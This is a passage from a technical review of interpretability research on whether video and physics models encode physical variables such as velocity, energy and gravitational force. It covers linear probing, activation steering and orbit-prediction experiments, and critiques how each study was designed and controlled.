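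The steering test used another probe to measure the result, so it shows control over the encoding but does not show that the model's own predictions would follow the altered direction. Joseph and colleagues also studied only encoders trained on masked video, and their probes performed much worse on scenes with several objects, where R² for velocity stayed well below 0.5.

### Targets made from a single frame

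V-JEPA 2 can encode direction partly because it receives clips. Some related models encode each frame separately, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that this leaves velocity out of the representation, however large the network is. Their main example is LeWorldModel (LeWM), a world model released in 2026. A world model here is a network that predicts the representation of the next frame from the current one and an action.

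The argument takes two steps. Without motion blur, an image oₜ depends only on the positions qₜ of the objects, so oₜ = g(qₜ), where g is the renderer. The encoder receives only that image, and its output is

zₜ = E(oₜ) = E(g(qₜ)).

A pendulum swinging left through its lowest point therefore has the same representation as one swinging right, whatever the encoder. The predictor is trained to match zₜ₊₁, which also comes from a single frame, so the target contains no velocity either. If the predictor sees only zₜ and the action, its best prediction is an average over all the velocities the system might have had.

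A planner that compares its prediction with a single goal image has the same limit. The image can specify where a cart should be, but not that it should stop there.

The proof is sound, but it shows less than the paper's broader statements suggest. It rules out velocity in the representation of a single frame, which is what probes and planners usually use, but not inside the predictor. Predicting the pendulum's position in the next frame requires its velocity, so training on a single-frame target still encourages a predictor that receives several frames to infer velocity. The official LeWM predictor receives three frames.

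Zhang, Liu and colleagues probed the released LeWM models in four simulated environments without retraining them. The probes recovered position with an R² of 0.94 to 0.98. Every score for velocity was within 0.005 of zero, whether the probe received the representation of one, two or three frames.

The proof predicts the failure for one frame but not for two or three, because successive positions determine an average velocity. The displacements may have been too small compared with the errors in the decoded positions. The probes may also have missed velocity information that was in the representation. In the environment where true position explains 7.7 per cent of the variance in velocity, if that position-only comparison was linear, a linear probe on a representation that encodes position so well should have scored about 0.07, but it scored −0.002. Testing a probe on the true positions in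 successive frames would help to distinguish between these explanations.

They also started the released model for PushT, a block-pushing task, from pairs of states with the same positions and opposite velocities. The true paths separated by more than 230 pixels, while the predicted ones separated by less than 1 per cent as much. This is weak evidence for the argument because the test conditions differed from those in training. The official version of PushT damps motion as strongly as its simulator allows, so objects stop at once. The researchers switched the damping off for the test, so the model had to predict coasting that it had not seen in training.

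### A separate code for motion

The proposed remedy, TI-JEPA, represents motion separately from pose. It encodes each frame into a pose code q and computes a motion code v from the differences between the pose codes of three successive frames. The network that computes v has no constant terms, so identical frames always give a motion code of zero. The predictor takes the current q, v and action and predicts the next q and v, so the prediction target includes motion.

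In small simulated environments, the motion code correlated with the true velocity at 0.57 for a free ball, 0.88 for a pendulum and 0.30 for a pole balanced on a cart. With the larger LeWM-style architecture, the correlation for the pole on a cart rose to 0.91. Zhang, Liu and colleagues then used the models to plan movements that stop at a goal. The table gives the average final distance from the goal, and the comparisons come from two separate sets of runs.

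| Environment | One-frame predictor | TI-JEPA, same runs | Three-frame predictor | TI-JEPA, same runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free ball | 0.230 | 0.178 | 0.234 | 0.276 |
| Pendulum | 0.647 | 0.292 | 0.153 | 0.175 |
| Cart and pole | 0.490 | 0.178 | 0.240 | 0.175 |

TI-JEPA clearly outperforms a predictor given one frame. Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe that comparison as matched for memory, but TI-JEPA's motion code draws on three frames, so it has information the one-frame predictor lacks. Compared with an ordinary predictor that is also given three frames, TI-JEPA does better only with the cart and pole. Its more reliable advantage is that its design keeps position and velocity apart, so they can be read separately.

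That advantage did not carry over to rendered images of a two-jointed robot arm, where the arm's angular velocity could not be read linearly from the motion code. Reversing the velocity made TI-JEPA's predictions separate more than twice as far as the true paths, and in the right direction only 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The researchers suspect that the random forces on the arm changed its velocity too quickly, but a test with shorter intervals was inconclusive.

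The argument does not apply to encoders that process several frames together, such as V-JEPA 2 and the network of Chen and colleagues, or to recurrent models such as PlaNet and Dreamer, which carry a memory from frame to frame and use it as their state. Motion blur or a speed display in the picture would break the first assumption. One frame would also be enough to determine the velocity in a system that always passes a given position at the same velocity.

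The argument applies to the prediction target in the robot version of V-JEPA 2, because Assran and colleagues encode each frame separately and train a new predictor to match the next frame's representation. But the predictor also receives earlier frames, the position of the robot's hand and the commanded movements. The planner works towards a single goal image, which cannot specify a speed. This mattered little for the arm itself in their experiments, because the controller waited for each movement to finish before starting the next.

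### Prediction error as physical surprise

Researchers can also look for physical knowledge in a model's errors. Infants look longer at events that break their expectations, and a model's prediction error might serve as a similar signal. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested this on V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. They measured the distance between the predicted and actual representations, which they called "surprise", and used it to decide which of two videos broke a physical rule. The error was significantly higher for implausible videos across three benchmarks. They took this as evidence against the idea that a system needs built-in knowledge of objects to develop an understanding of physics.

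In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) question what latent prediction error measures, since an unusual colour or a fast movement can make a video hard to predict even when nothing physically impossible happens. To separate difficulty from impossibility, their main experiment shows a ball dropping towards either a solid platform or a gap, then either stopping at the height of the platform or continuing to fall. For each of 256 versions of the scene, the largest V-JEPA 2 model received the first 12 of 48 frames and predicted the representation of the rest.

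| Setting | Possible event | Impossible event | Error, impossible minus possible | Possible events flagged | Impossible events missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Ball stops | Ball passes through | −0.0067 | 100% | 46% |
| Gap | Ball falls | Ball stops in mid-air | +0.0069 | 38% | 1% |

Stopping produced a higher error than falling in both settings, so the higher error correctly identified the impossible event over the gap but not on the platform. The last two columns apply a single error threshold, which Hristov and colleagues chose using 24 separate versions of the scene. The threshold was 53.9 per cent accurate across both settings, close to guessing.

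Stopping raised the error by 0.0067 when there was something to stop the ball and by 0.0069 when there was nothing. These increases are almost equal, which is stronger evidence than the reversal alone that the error does not reflect solidity. If it did, the increases should have differed greatly. The model may have predicted that the ball would keep falling, or a ball at mid-height may be harder to predict for some other reason, and the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

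Other controls support the same conclusion. On videos of collisions, falling dominoes and objects pushed by water, replacing a clip with one endlessly repeated frame usually raised the error of a smaller V-JEPA 2 model. Shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered it. The encoder saw the whole clip before making its prediction, so these results apply to one way of computing the score, not to forecasting in general. Three models that take actions as input, including LeWM, made larger errors when given the wrong action. But for one of them, DINO-WM, changing the colours raised the error about sixteen times as much as a wrong action that altered a similar amount of the picture.

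Hristov and colleagues also trained linear probes on the large V-JEPA 2's activations, using the newer IntPhys2 benchmark. The probes distinguished possible from impossible events with 57.9 per cent accuracy, far below the 85 to 95 per cent that Joseph and colleagues found on the original IntPhys. The largest VideoMAE-v2, which had also passed the older test, scored 49.2 per cent. The studies used different layers, training clips and benchmarks, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one of these, but high accuracy on IntPhys evidently does not guarantee high accuracy on harder scenes.

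The earlier result on intuitive physics still holds for matched pairs of videos. Hristov and colleagues tested a later model on one family of simulated scenes, and the impossible video in a pair will still get the higher error when its event is also harder to predict. But their experiment gives reason to doubt that a high error on a new video means something impossible happened in it. Developers already use such scores to select physically plausible clips from video generators. A selector that behaved like the model in the platform test would select the clip in which the ball falls through the platform.

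## Testing whether a model uses a decoded variable

A probe can recover a variable that does not affect a network's output. Training does not push a network to remove an unused variable that does not hurt performance.

A high probe score also doesn't show that the network worked out the variable itself. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* reports that linear probes on the best of three video generators distinguish physically possible clips from impossible ones with about 81 per cent accuracy, while the same kind of probe does no better than chance on the compressed video that the generators take as input. But Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, found that the compressed video does contain the information. After a fixed calculation of the size of the local change from frame to frame, a linear probe could pick out the impossible clip in 78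 per cent of pairs. The generator may therefore only have put the information into a form that a linear probe can read.

To test whether a model uses a variable, researchers have to change the model's activations. Amnesic probing removes the variable from them and measures how the network's behaviour changes. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* instead adds noise to one layer throughout generation, then uses probes to judge whether the finished video has become less plausible. Kneifl and colleagues summarise the outcome as a mismatch between how well plausibility can be decoded from a layer and how much that layer influences plausibility. However, noise disrupts everything a layer computes, so this test cannot show which variable mattered.

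### Adding a direction to the activations

Steering is more selective. If h is the list of activations at some layer, and d is a direction that seems to encode the variable, the researcher replaces h with

h + αd

and lets the network continue. The number α sets the size and sign of the push. Setting it to zero, with the same random start, shows what the network would have produced anyway.

Pushing the activations along random directions, by the same distance as along d, shows how much any push of that size disturbs the output. In a layer with 1,024 activations, a random direction typically overlaps with d by only 1/√1024, or about 3 per cent, so it carries little of the variable. If pushing along d changes the output as expected and pushing along random directions does not, the later layers depend on something that lies along d. If pushing along d does not have the expected effect, the result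 is harder to interpret, because the direction may be wrong or the push too weak.

Researchers usually take d either from a probe's weights or from the difference between the average activations of two contrasting groups. These two directions can differ. In the earlier example, the network encodes a variable s and a disturbance n as h₁ = s + n and h₂ = n. The best probe for s computes h₁ − h₂, which equals s, so its direction is (1, −1). Adding α times that direction raises h₁ by α and lowers h₂ by α. This changes n as well as s, because the network would have encoded the same activations if s had risen by 2α and n had fallen by α.

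The difference in means between groups with high and low s avoids this if n has the same average in both groups. It then points along (1, 0), which changes only s. If the average of n also differs between the groups, this direction mixes the two variables too.

### Turning a rolling ball around

In October 2026, Kneifl and colleagues combined probing and steering in three openly available video diffusion models. A diffusion model generates a video by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. These three also take a first frame and a text prompt as input.

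The researchers rendered 200 videos for each of three scenes: a rolling ball, two colliding balls and a thrown ball. They mixed each video with noise, passed it through the model once, and trained linear probes on the average activations of the patches covering the moving objects. The table shows R² at a noise level where signal and noise are equally strong. The figures in brackets are the gain over a similar probe on the model's input (the noisy video and the clean first frame).

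| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling speed | 0.98 (+0.14) | 0.98 (+0.13) | 0.91 (+0.13) |
| Rolling direction, x component | 0.99 (+0.07) | 0.99 (+0.25) | 0.87 (−0.01) |
| Total momentum in a collision | 0.74 (+0.24) | 0.76 (+0.54) | 0.58 (−0.01) |
| Angle between colliding balls' paths | 0.54 (+0.59) | 0.33 (+0.31) | 0.03 (−0.02) |
| Gravity | 0.92 (+0.65) | 0.90 (+0.69) | 0.61 (+0.31) |
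| Launch angle | 0.95 (+0.69) | 0.92 (+0.58) | 0.83 (+0.65) |

Probes also recovered mass, radius and kinetic energy well for the rolling ball. In the table, the model's processing improves recovery most for gravity and launch angle, since a linear probe recovers little of either even from noise-free input. Ghorbani's result suggests that a nonlinear probe on the input might narrow some of the gaps between input and model.

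For the steering test, Kneifl and colleagues chose the simplest variable, whether the ball rolls left or right. They trained a probe with a separate vector for each patch of the video. While the model generated a new clip, they rotated the activations at each patch about a quarter of the way towards that patch's vector. They did this at one layer and only during the first 10 of 40 denoising steps, when the video is still mostly noise.

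The prompt described a ball at rest that begins to roll and leaves through the left or right edge of the frame. The researchers selected 52 random starts from which the ball rolled left without steering. They then reran each start with steering towards the right and counted a flip if the ball rolled right. An automatic tracker classified the ball's direction in each clip, except where it was unclear.

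| Condition and outcome | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rightward push, ball rolls right | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| No push, but a prompt asking for the right edge, ball rolls right | 30% | 1.7% | 4% |
| Leftward push, ball rolls right | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Leftward push, ball still rolls left | 77% | 50% | 33% |

Three of these percentages cannot come from exactly 52 clips, though this hardly affects the comparison. For example, 23 flips out of 52 would be 44 per cent and 24 would be 46, so the 45 per cent for Wan must come from a slightly different number of clips.

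The leftward push is the most informative control. It uses the same settings as the rightward push, but it never made a ball roll right. If any push of this size made the model choose a side again, some balls would have rolled right after either push. The prompt is a less demanding comparison, because changing its wording had almost no effect in two of the models.

Kneifl and colleagues did not try random directions, and the leftward push cannot fully replace them. A leftward push would suppress rightward rolling even if it also disrupted the model's choice, so some of the flips under the rightward push could still come from general disruption. The last row shows that disruption is common. In Open-Sora, two-thirds of the balls that had been rolling left no longer counted as rolling left after a leftward push. Still, the contrast between the two pushes is good evidence that all three models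 use something along this direction to determine which way the ball rolls.

The team found no usable steering direction for speed, momentum, gravity or any other quantity. The only high-scoring probes for these quantities used activations averaged over patches, which give one vector for the whole clip. When the researchers tried to turn the ball with an averaged vector, weak steering had no effect, and strong steering smeared or shifted the whole picture before the ball changed course. The ball covers only a few patches, so in one example averaging kept about 3 per cent of the direction's squared length and spread it over the background.

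Using a separate vector for each patch avoids this problem but requires far more data. A Wan clip has 32,760 patches, and 200 videos were too few to fit that many vectors for the other quantities. The failure therefore does not show whether the models use the speed or gravity that probes can decode.

### Adding and removing vortices

A direction that has a similar effect in several physical systems would be better evidence of a general concept. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions in Walrus, a network trained on simulations of fluids and many other physical systems. Walrus predicts the next state of a simulation from the preceding ones.

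They began with shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid move at different speeds. Some of these simulations form vortices and others stay smooth. The researchers recorded the activations of the last layer before the decoder, normalised them, averaged them within each group, and took the difference:

Δ = (average with vortices) − (average without vortices).

During a rollout they added a multiple of Δ at every time step, then rescaled the activations to their original length.

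Subtracting more of this direction from a flow with two vortices made the flow smoother. That result alone would not be convincing, because Walrus predicts the change from one state to the next, and a subtraction that merely set those changes to zero would also stop vortices from forming. The team therefore also added the direction to initially smooth flows. Small additions started some rotation, and strengths of about 0.4 to 0.5 produced well-formed vortices.

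They found two further directions in the same way. One came from simulations that differed in how quickly a substance diffuses through the fluid, by a factor of fifty in the files they list. Adding this direction blurred the boundary between fluids, and subtracting it made the boundary sharper. The other came from identical simulations sampled at different time intervals. Adding it made a vortex form earlier, and subtracting it delayed the vortex. This "speed" direction might not represent time, because adding any direction that enlarged every predicted change would also make the simulation run faster.

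Fear and colleagues usually averaged a direction over all positions before transferring it to another system. In a fluid heated from below, adding the vortex direction made convection patterns larger and made them appear earlier, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. In a simulation of two gases, adding it increased the number and size of rotating features, especially along shock fronts, where one would expect them. Applying the speed direction made those fronts move faster or slower.

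The most surprising transfer was to the Gray–Scott system, in which two chemicals react and spread. It has no fluid flow, so it cannot contain vortices in the usual sense. Adding the vortex direction nevertheless turned small moving spots into spirals. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus may have learned an abstract representation of rotation. But Gray–Scott systems also form spirals on their own under other settings, and Walrus's training data probably included such spirals, so adding the direction may only have switched its output from one learned pattern to another.

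Pushing along random directions would show how easily that happens, but the study does not include this test. It also presents its results as images and does not measure quantities such as the total rotation in a flow. The evidence for transfer is therefore suggestive but weaker than the evidence within shear flow, where opposite pushes had opposite visible effects.

Steering the last layer limits the conclusion further, because the decoder turns that layer's activations directly into the predicted fields. An effect there shows that the decoder uses the direction to produce a vortex, but not that earlier layers use it to compute how the flow develops. Fear and colleagues leave open whether Walrus simulates the consequences of a real disturbance or just makes its output look more like a vortex. A useful test would be to steer for a few steps, stop, and compare the rest of the rollout with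 a conventional simulation started from the same state.

### Judging the result with the same probe

A steering study needs a measure of success that does not depend on the steering direction. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) steered a small VideoMAE encoder but did not generate any steered video, so success meant changing the output of a probe applied to the representation.

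Alam trained the probe to distinguish possible from impossible events at layer 5, where it was 70 per cent accurate, and added its weight vector, normalised and scaled by α, to the activations. The average probability of "impossible" rose from about 0.60 to 1 with α at 5 and fell to 0 with α at −5. But Alam used the same probe to choose the direction and to measure the effect. Its score is w·h + b, where h now stands for the average activations and w for the probe's weights. Adding αw/‖w‖ to h changes the score by exactly α‖w‖, so the result would be the same even if VideoMAE never used physical plausibility.

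Alam also found that pushes at layers 6 to 11 had no effect and concluded that the relevant representation is localised in layer 5 and earlier. The lack of effect also follows from the set-up, because the verdict is read from layer 5, which the network has already computed by the time a later push occurs. Pushes at layers 0 to 4 did change the verdict, so their effect carried through to layer 5, but this does not show that they affected VideoMAE's own output. The earlier steering test by Joseph and colleagues used a separate probe trained on other clips, which removes the most direct circularity. The rolling-ball test measured the motion in a finished video.

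### Correcting a drifting energy

Another way to test whether a network uses a variable is to correct an error in the network's state and see whether its predictions improve. Bao (2026) did this in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, using the world model of DreamerV3, which is a recurrent network. Bao trained three copies on video of a frictionless pendulum, without physical labels.

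The pendulum's energy is constant within each recording but differs between recordings. Bao searched for a function C of the network's state with the same property, using the ratio

(average variance of C within a recording) / (total variance of C),

which is zero for a perfectly conserved quantity. The candidates were polynomials of up to the fourth degree in twelve coordinates of the state. A second criterion favoured functions related to the network's own predicted motion in the way that energy is related to a pendulum's.

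The functions found in the three trained networks had correlations of 0.967 to 0.975 with the true energy. In six untrained networks, the correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.91, so energy can be decodable before a network has learned anything. The same search on three networks trained on a damped pendulum, which loses energy, found no comparable quantity.

When the frictionless networks predicted ahead without new frames, C drifted away from its starting value C₀. At each step, Bao moved the twelve coordinates z back towards it:

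z ← z − α(C(z) − C₀)∇C/‖∇C‖².

Here ∇C is the direction in which C rises fastest. When the drift is small, each correction removes a fraction α of it, so the strongest setting, α = 0.4, removes about 40 per cent at every step. At that setting, the error over 50 predicted frames fell by 2.9, 3.3 and 3.5 per cent in the three networks. In the damped networks, the same procedure raised the error by 0.5 per cent.

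Bao also replaced C with each of 20 random polynomials in each network. The median change was a 53.9 per cent increase in error, and the error fell in only 7 of the 60 trials. All seven were in the same network, where the best random polynomial cut the error by 21.9 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent for C. Bao does not know why that network differs.

The large median increase makes the contrast look stronger than it is. A random polynomial normally changes as the pendulum swings, so holding it constant interferes with the correct motion. Bao matched the random polynomials to C in norm, but apparently not in how far the resulting corrections moved the state. Random pushes of the same size as the corrections based on C would be a fairer control. Bao also tested the correction on the same 52 recordings used to fit C.

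Even so, the predictions improved in all three networks, so they must depend on the part of the state that the correction changed. The gain of about 3 per cent suggests that the drift in this quantity that the correction can remove accounts for only a small part of the prediction error.

### What a changed output can hide

Pushing a network's activations to change a decoded variable can move them into a range they never reach on real input. Suppose a network encodes an angle as a point on a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of the straight line from 0° to 120° is half a unit from the centre, so it doesn't encode any angle. The output at such a point may reflect how the network handles unfamiliar activations rather than how it uses the variable.

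In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) used a video model of a car in a valley and moved the car's encoded position from one side to the other in 20 steps. Along a straight line through the activations, the car became blurred or appeared in an ambiguous place, then jumped to its destination. When they followed a curve fitted to activations from real frames, the car moved smoothly. Both paths ended at the same point, so the last frame alone would not have shown the problem.

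Fitting such a curve requires knowing the variable's value in many frames. *Physics Steering* takes the simpler precaution of restoring the activations to their original length. This does not guarantee a realistic state, because activations of normal length can still form a combination that no real input produces. Fear and colleagues found that when a flow was far from forming vortices, pushing the activations hard enough to create one completely distorted the velocity and pressure fields.

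Weaker pushes can have side effects too. Subtracting the vortex direction from a smooth flow inverted its pressure field, although removing rotation should have flattened it. The direction still had its spatial layout, so it probably contained something like an image of an average vortex, and subtracting it left a negative of that image. Averaging the direction over positions largely removed the inversion. In the gas simulation, steering along the speed direction also created new rotating features. To detect such effects, researchers need to measure the variables that should not change. Kneifl and colleagues report which way the steered ball rolled, but not whether it kept its speed and size.

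A successful push also gives little evidence about whether a model has learned physical laws if it only changes a coarse outcome, such as whether a ball rolls left or right. The same laws of motion allow both directions, so reversing the ball does not test whether the model's predictions follow them. Kneifl and colleagues note that their probes read physical states and do not test whether the law relating those states holds.

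Testing a law would require changing a variable by a known amount and checking the size of the effect. In the thrown-ball videos, gravity is very weak, between 0.14 and 0.26 metres per second squared. Raising its encoded value from 0.20 to 0.24 should leave the ball ½ × 0.04 × 3² = 0.18 metres lower after three seconds and 0.045 metres lower after 1.5 seconds, without changing its horizontal motion. Kneifl and colleagues could not run this test because they had no direction that would steer gravity.

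## Testing whether a model that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law

Planetary orbits make it possible to test for a law as well as for variables, because two well-known descriptions predict the same motion. Johannes Kepler described each planet's path as an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton explained the path by a force,

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the Sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that predicts a planet's next position might have learned either description, or neither. Vafa and colleagues argue that their network had not learned Newton's. Liu and colleagues reply that a few changes to the training bring the force out.

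### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets and a star with 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass. They recorded positions every week in half of the systems and every six months in the other half. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 109 million parameters on these records. Transformers usually work with discrete tokens, so the researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had the network predict the next bin. The training set contained 20 billion tokens.

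On held-out solar systems the predictions had an R² above 0.9999. A planet moves little in a week, so simply predicting its last position again would also score well. The network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that baseline's one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another and calculated each path from Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time. Kepler's laws therefore describe these data exactly, without reference to a force.

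### The inductive bias probe

A learner's inductive bias is the kind of function it tends to learn when many functions fit its limited data. Vafa and colleagues measure it with the transfer test described earlier. They fine-tune the network (continue its training) on small data sets whose labels depend only on the state.

A counter starts on square 1 of a line of two squares and can move right (R), move left (L) or stay (S). The sequences SS and RL end on square 1, and RS and SR end on square 2, so these four inputs lead to only two states. A researcher gives each square a random label, 0 or 1, shows a network the labels of SS and RS, and asks it to predict the labels of RL and SR. A network that relies on the final square gives RL the same label as SS, while one that relies on the first move gives RL the same label as RS.

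| Labels shown for SS and RS | Labels given to RL and SR, going by the square | Labels given to RL and SR, going by the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

Both networks fit the labels they saw perfectly and differ only in how they extrapolate. The probe measures this difference with two scores. R-IB measures how often two inputs in the same state get the same label, which is every time for the first network and half the time for the second. D-IB measures how often two inputs in different states get different labels, which is half the time for the first network and a quarter of the time for the second. Half is the most one can expect for D-IB here, because the random labels of the two squares coincide half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect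 and 0 is uninformative. Both scores are needed, because a network that gives every input the same label has a perfect R-IB, and one that guesses at random has a high D-IB.

For orbits, the state consists of six numbers: two for the planet's position relative to the star, two for its relative velocity, and the two masses. The researchers made 100 data sets of 100 points each, labelled the points in each set with a different linear function of the state, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each set. They compared the copies with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. If the oracle consistently treats two points as similar, a network that extrapolates from the same state should too. The transformer did not, and often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones. A second transformer, trained on pairs of bodies with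 comparable masses, did no better.

Vafa and colleagues say that the probe does not depend on how the state is written, because it only checks whether two states are equal. This is true for the counter but not for the orbits, where the oracle fits simple functions of position, velocity and mass. An oracle given the shape of the ellipse and the planet's place on it would have the same information but measure similarity differently, so a network that represented ellipses perfectly could fall short of the first oracle. Even that network should give nearly equal answers for nearly equal states, because a small change in position and velocity changes the ellipse only a little. The transformer's failure on similar states is therefore hard to explain by a different choice of variables.

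### Five formulas for one force

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to predict gravitational force. They gave it the true force for 1 per cent of the observations of our solar system, and it predicted the force poorly for the rest. They then fine-tuned the transformer on the size of the force in thousands of two-body systems and looked for the law that its predictions implied.

For this they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The search could combine the masses and the distance using addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals. They ran it on five samples, which they call galaxies, of 1,000 predictions each.

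| Sample | Formula found for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] · 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of the laws the search found resembles Newton's law, and three do not contain the distance. The same search found the true law in all five samples when it was run on an oracle's predictions, so the search itself works.

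The oracle had an easier task, though. It predicted the force at each test point by averaging the forces at the two labelled points with the most similar states. The test used the 5,000 points closest to labelled ones, so this average was almost right. The oracle also received both masses, whereas the transformer could hardly infer the planet's mass, m₁, from positions, because a light planet follows practically the same path whatever its mass. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two labelled moments from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. A network could work out the product m₁m₂ from these moments if it connected them with the rest of the orbit.

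The table is good evidence that the transformer's predictions do not follow Newton's law, but poor evidence for the paper's conclusion that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five samples came from the predictions of one fine-tuned network on one test set, so one function produced them all. If m₁ is in solar masses, as in the training data, it never exceeds 0.001, and the formula for Galaxy 2 gives about 0.54 for every planet. The formulas for Galaxies 3 and 4 put the reciprocal of m₁ inside a sine, which makes their values jump about almost like random numbers. Symbolic regression returns a formula even when no short formula fits, and the paper does not report how well these five fit.

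The researchers also tested three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave the models the positions in five solar systems, with ten forces labelled in each system, but did not say that the labels were forces. Most of the models' predictions were also poor, but the test was small and these models are now several generations old.

### Squares on a line and Othello boards

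The two-score version of the probe applies directly to systems with discrete states. Vafa and colleagues tested it on lines of two to five squares and on the board game Othello, in which the state is the arrangement of pieces on 64 squares. They trained five types of network to predict the next move from the moves so far. All five predicted a legal move every time on the line of five squares and more than 99 per cent of the time in Othello.

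The table shows their probe scores. The last column gives accuracy on a new task, predicting which colour has more pieces on the board, for networks with and without the earlier training on moves.

| Network | Five squares, R-IB / D-IB | Othello, R-IB / D-IB | Othello, untrained network, R-IB / D-IB | Majority colour, trained / untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 / 0.80 | 0.63 / 0.80 | 0.23 / 0.99 | 79% / 76% |
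| LSTM | 0.78 / 0.92 | 0.56 / 0.61 | 0.44 / 0.68 | 90% / 79% |
| Transformer | 0.48 / 0.68 | 0.70 / 0.62 | 0.71 / 0.84 | 96% / 75% |
| Mamba | 0.57 / 0.87 | 0.68 / 0.73 | 0.30 / 0.93 | 94% / 82% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 / 0.86 | 0.65 / 0.69 | 0.47 / 0.90 | 97% / 82% |

The scores on the line fell as the line grew from two squares to five. On Othello, the transformer scored no better after training than before. Yet training on moves raised its accuracy on the majority colour from 75 to 96 per cent, so it had learned something useful that the two scores did not reflect.

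Vafa and colleagues state that networks with better probe scores transfer better to new tasks, and they report correlations of up to 0.97, without signs. Recalculating these from the published tables, with all ten networks and the paper's combined score, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), gives the same sizes, but higher combined scores go with worse transfer. Much of this comes from the untrained RNN, whose nearly random guesses give it a D-IB of 0.99. Among the trained networks, the RNN also has the highest combined score and the lowest accuracy on all three new tasks. A low probe score therefore does not reliably predict poor transfer, at least in Othello.

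The paper's account of what the networks learn instead is more convincing. When the researchers fine-tuned a Mamba network to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right set of legal moves. They then split D-IB by whether two different boards allow the same moves. The transformer scored 0.46 on pairs that allow the same moves and 0.63 on pairs that allow different ones. The second score was also higher for the other networks, five in all, in both games. This is a plausible result of training, since choosing a legal next move requires knowing only which moves are legal.

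However, general similarity could produce part of the gap. On a line of five squares, the three middle squares allow the same moves, but they are also closer together, on average 1.3 squares apart compared with 2.3 for the other pairs. Othello boards with the same legal moves are probably more alike in other ways too. Comparing equally similar pairs, some with the same legal moves and some with different ones, would separate the two explanations.

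### Three changes to the training

Liu and colleagues attribute the missing force to the way the transformer was trained. Their first objection is to the 7,000 bins. Each bin is represented by an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is random at the start of training, so the network has to learn which bins are close together. They tested the released network with a linear probe and recovered a bin's position from its embedding with an R² of only 0.86. They call this a deal breaker because the force depends on distance.

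An R² of 0.86 over a range of 100 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun) leaves a typical error of about 11 units, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. The network predicts positions far more accurately than that, so it must recover them in some other way, perhaps in later layers. The poor map probably makes the force harder to learn, but it isn't enough to show that the network hasn't learned the force.

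Fewer bins give a better map. In experiments with simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that the shortfall 1 − R² grew roughly as V^1.33 with the number of bins V and shrank as D^−1.15 with the number of training tokens D. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the shortfall the same. They preferred to drop the bins and give the network continuous coordinates.

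Continuous coordinates cause a different problem, because small errors accumulate during a rollout until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off. Bins limit this by forcing every prediction onto a fixed grid, which may be why Vafa and colleagues found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues' second change was instead to add random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict the correct next position from slightly wrong ones. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates worked better than bins at every size of training set they tried.

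Their third change limits how far back the network can look. If the central mass is known, Newton's law predicts the next position from just the current and previous ones. The transformer had access to enough past positions to fit an ellipse and continue along it. Liu and colleagues trained networks on single orbits around a fixed sun, giving them either 2 or 100 positions at a time, and used linear probes to look for the quantities in Newton's law and the parameters of the ellipse. These parameters were the lengths of the two half-axes and a vector that gives the ellipse's orientation and elongation.

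| Quantity recovered by the best probe | 2 positions visible | 100 positions visible |
|---|---|---|
| Force | R² about 0.999 | R² about 0.9 |
| Ellipse parameters | R² about 0.9 | R² about 0.998 |

They call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The Keplerian network predicted better, which they attribute to its robustness to noise. In their units, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 has a speed of 1. An error of 0.1 in each of two positions, the noise level that worked best for them, produces an error of about 0.7 in each component of the velocity. Using a hundred positions averages out much of that error.

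### One step of an orbit

The experiments of Liu and colleagues use units in which GM, the constant G times the mass of the sun, is 1, and a time step Δt of 0.2. Newton's law says that the acceleration at position **r** is −GM**r**/|**r**|³. The change in displacement from one step to the next is roughly this acceleration times Δt², so

**r**(next) ≈ 2**r**(now) − **r**(before) − Δt² · GM · **r**(now)/|**r**(now)|³.

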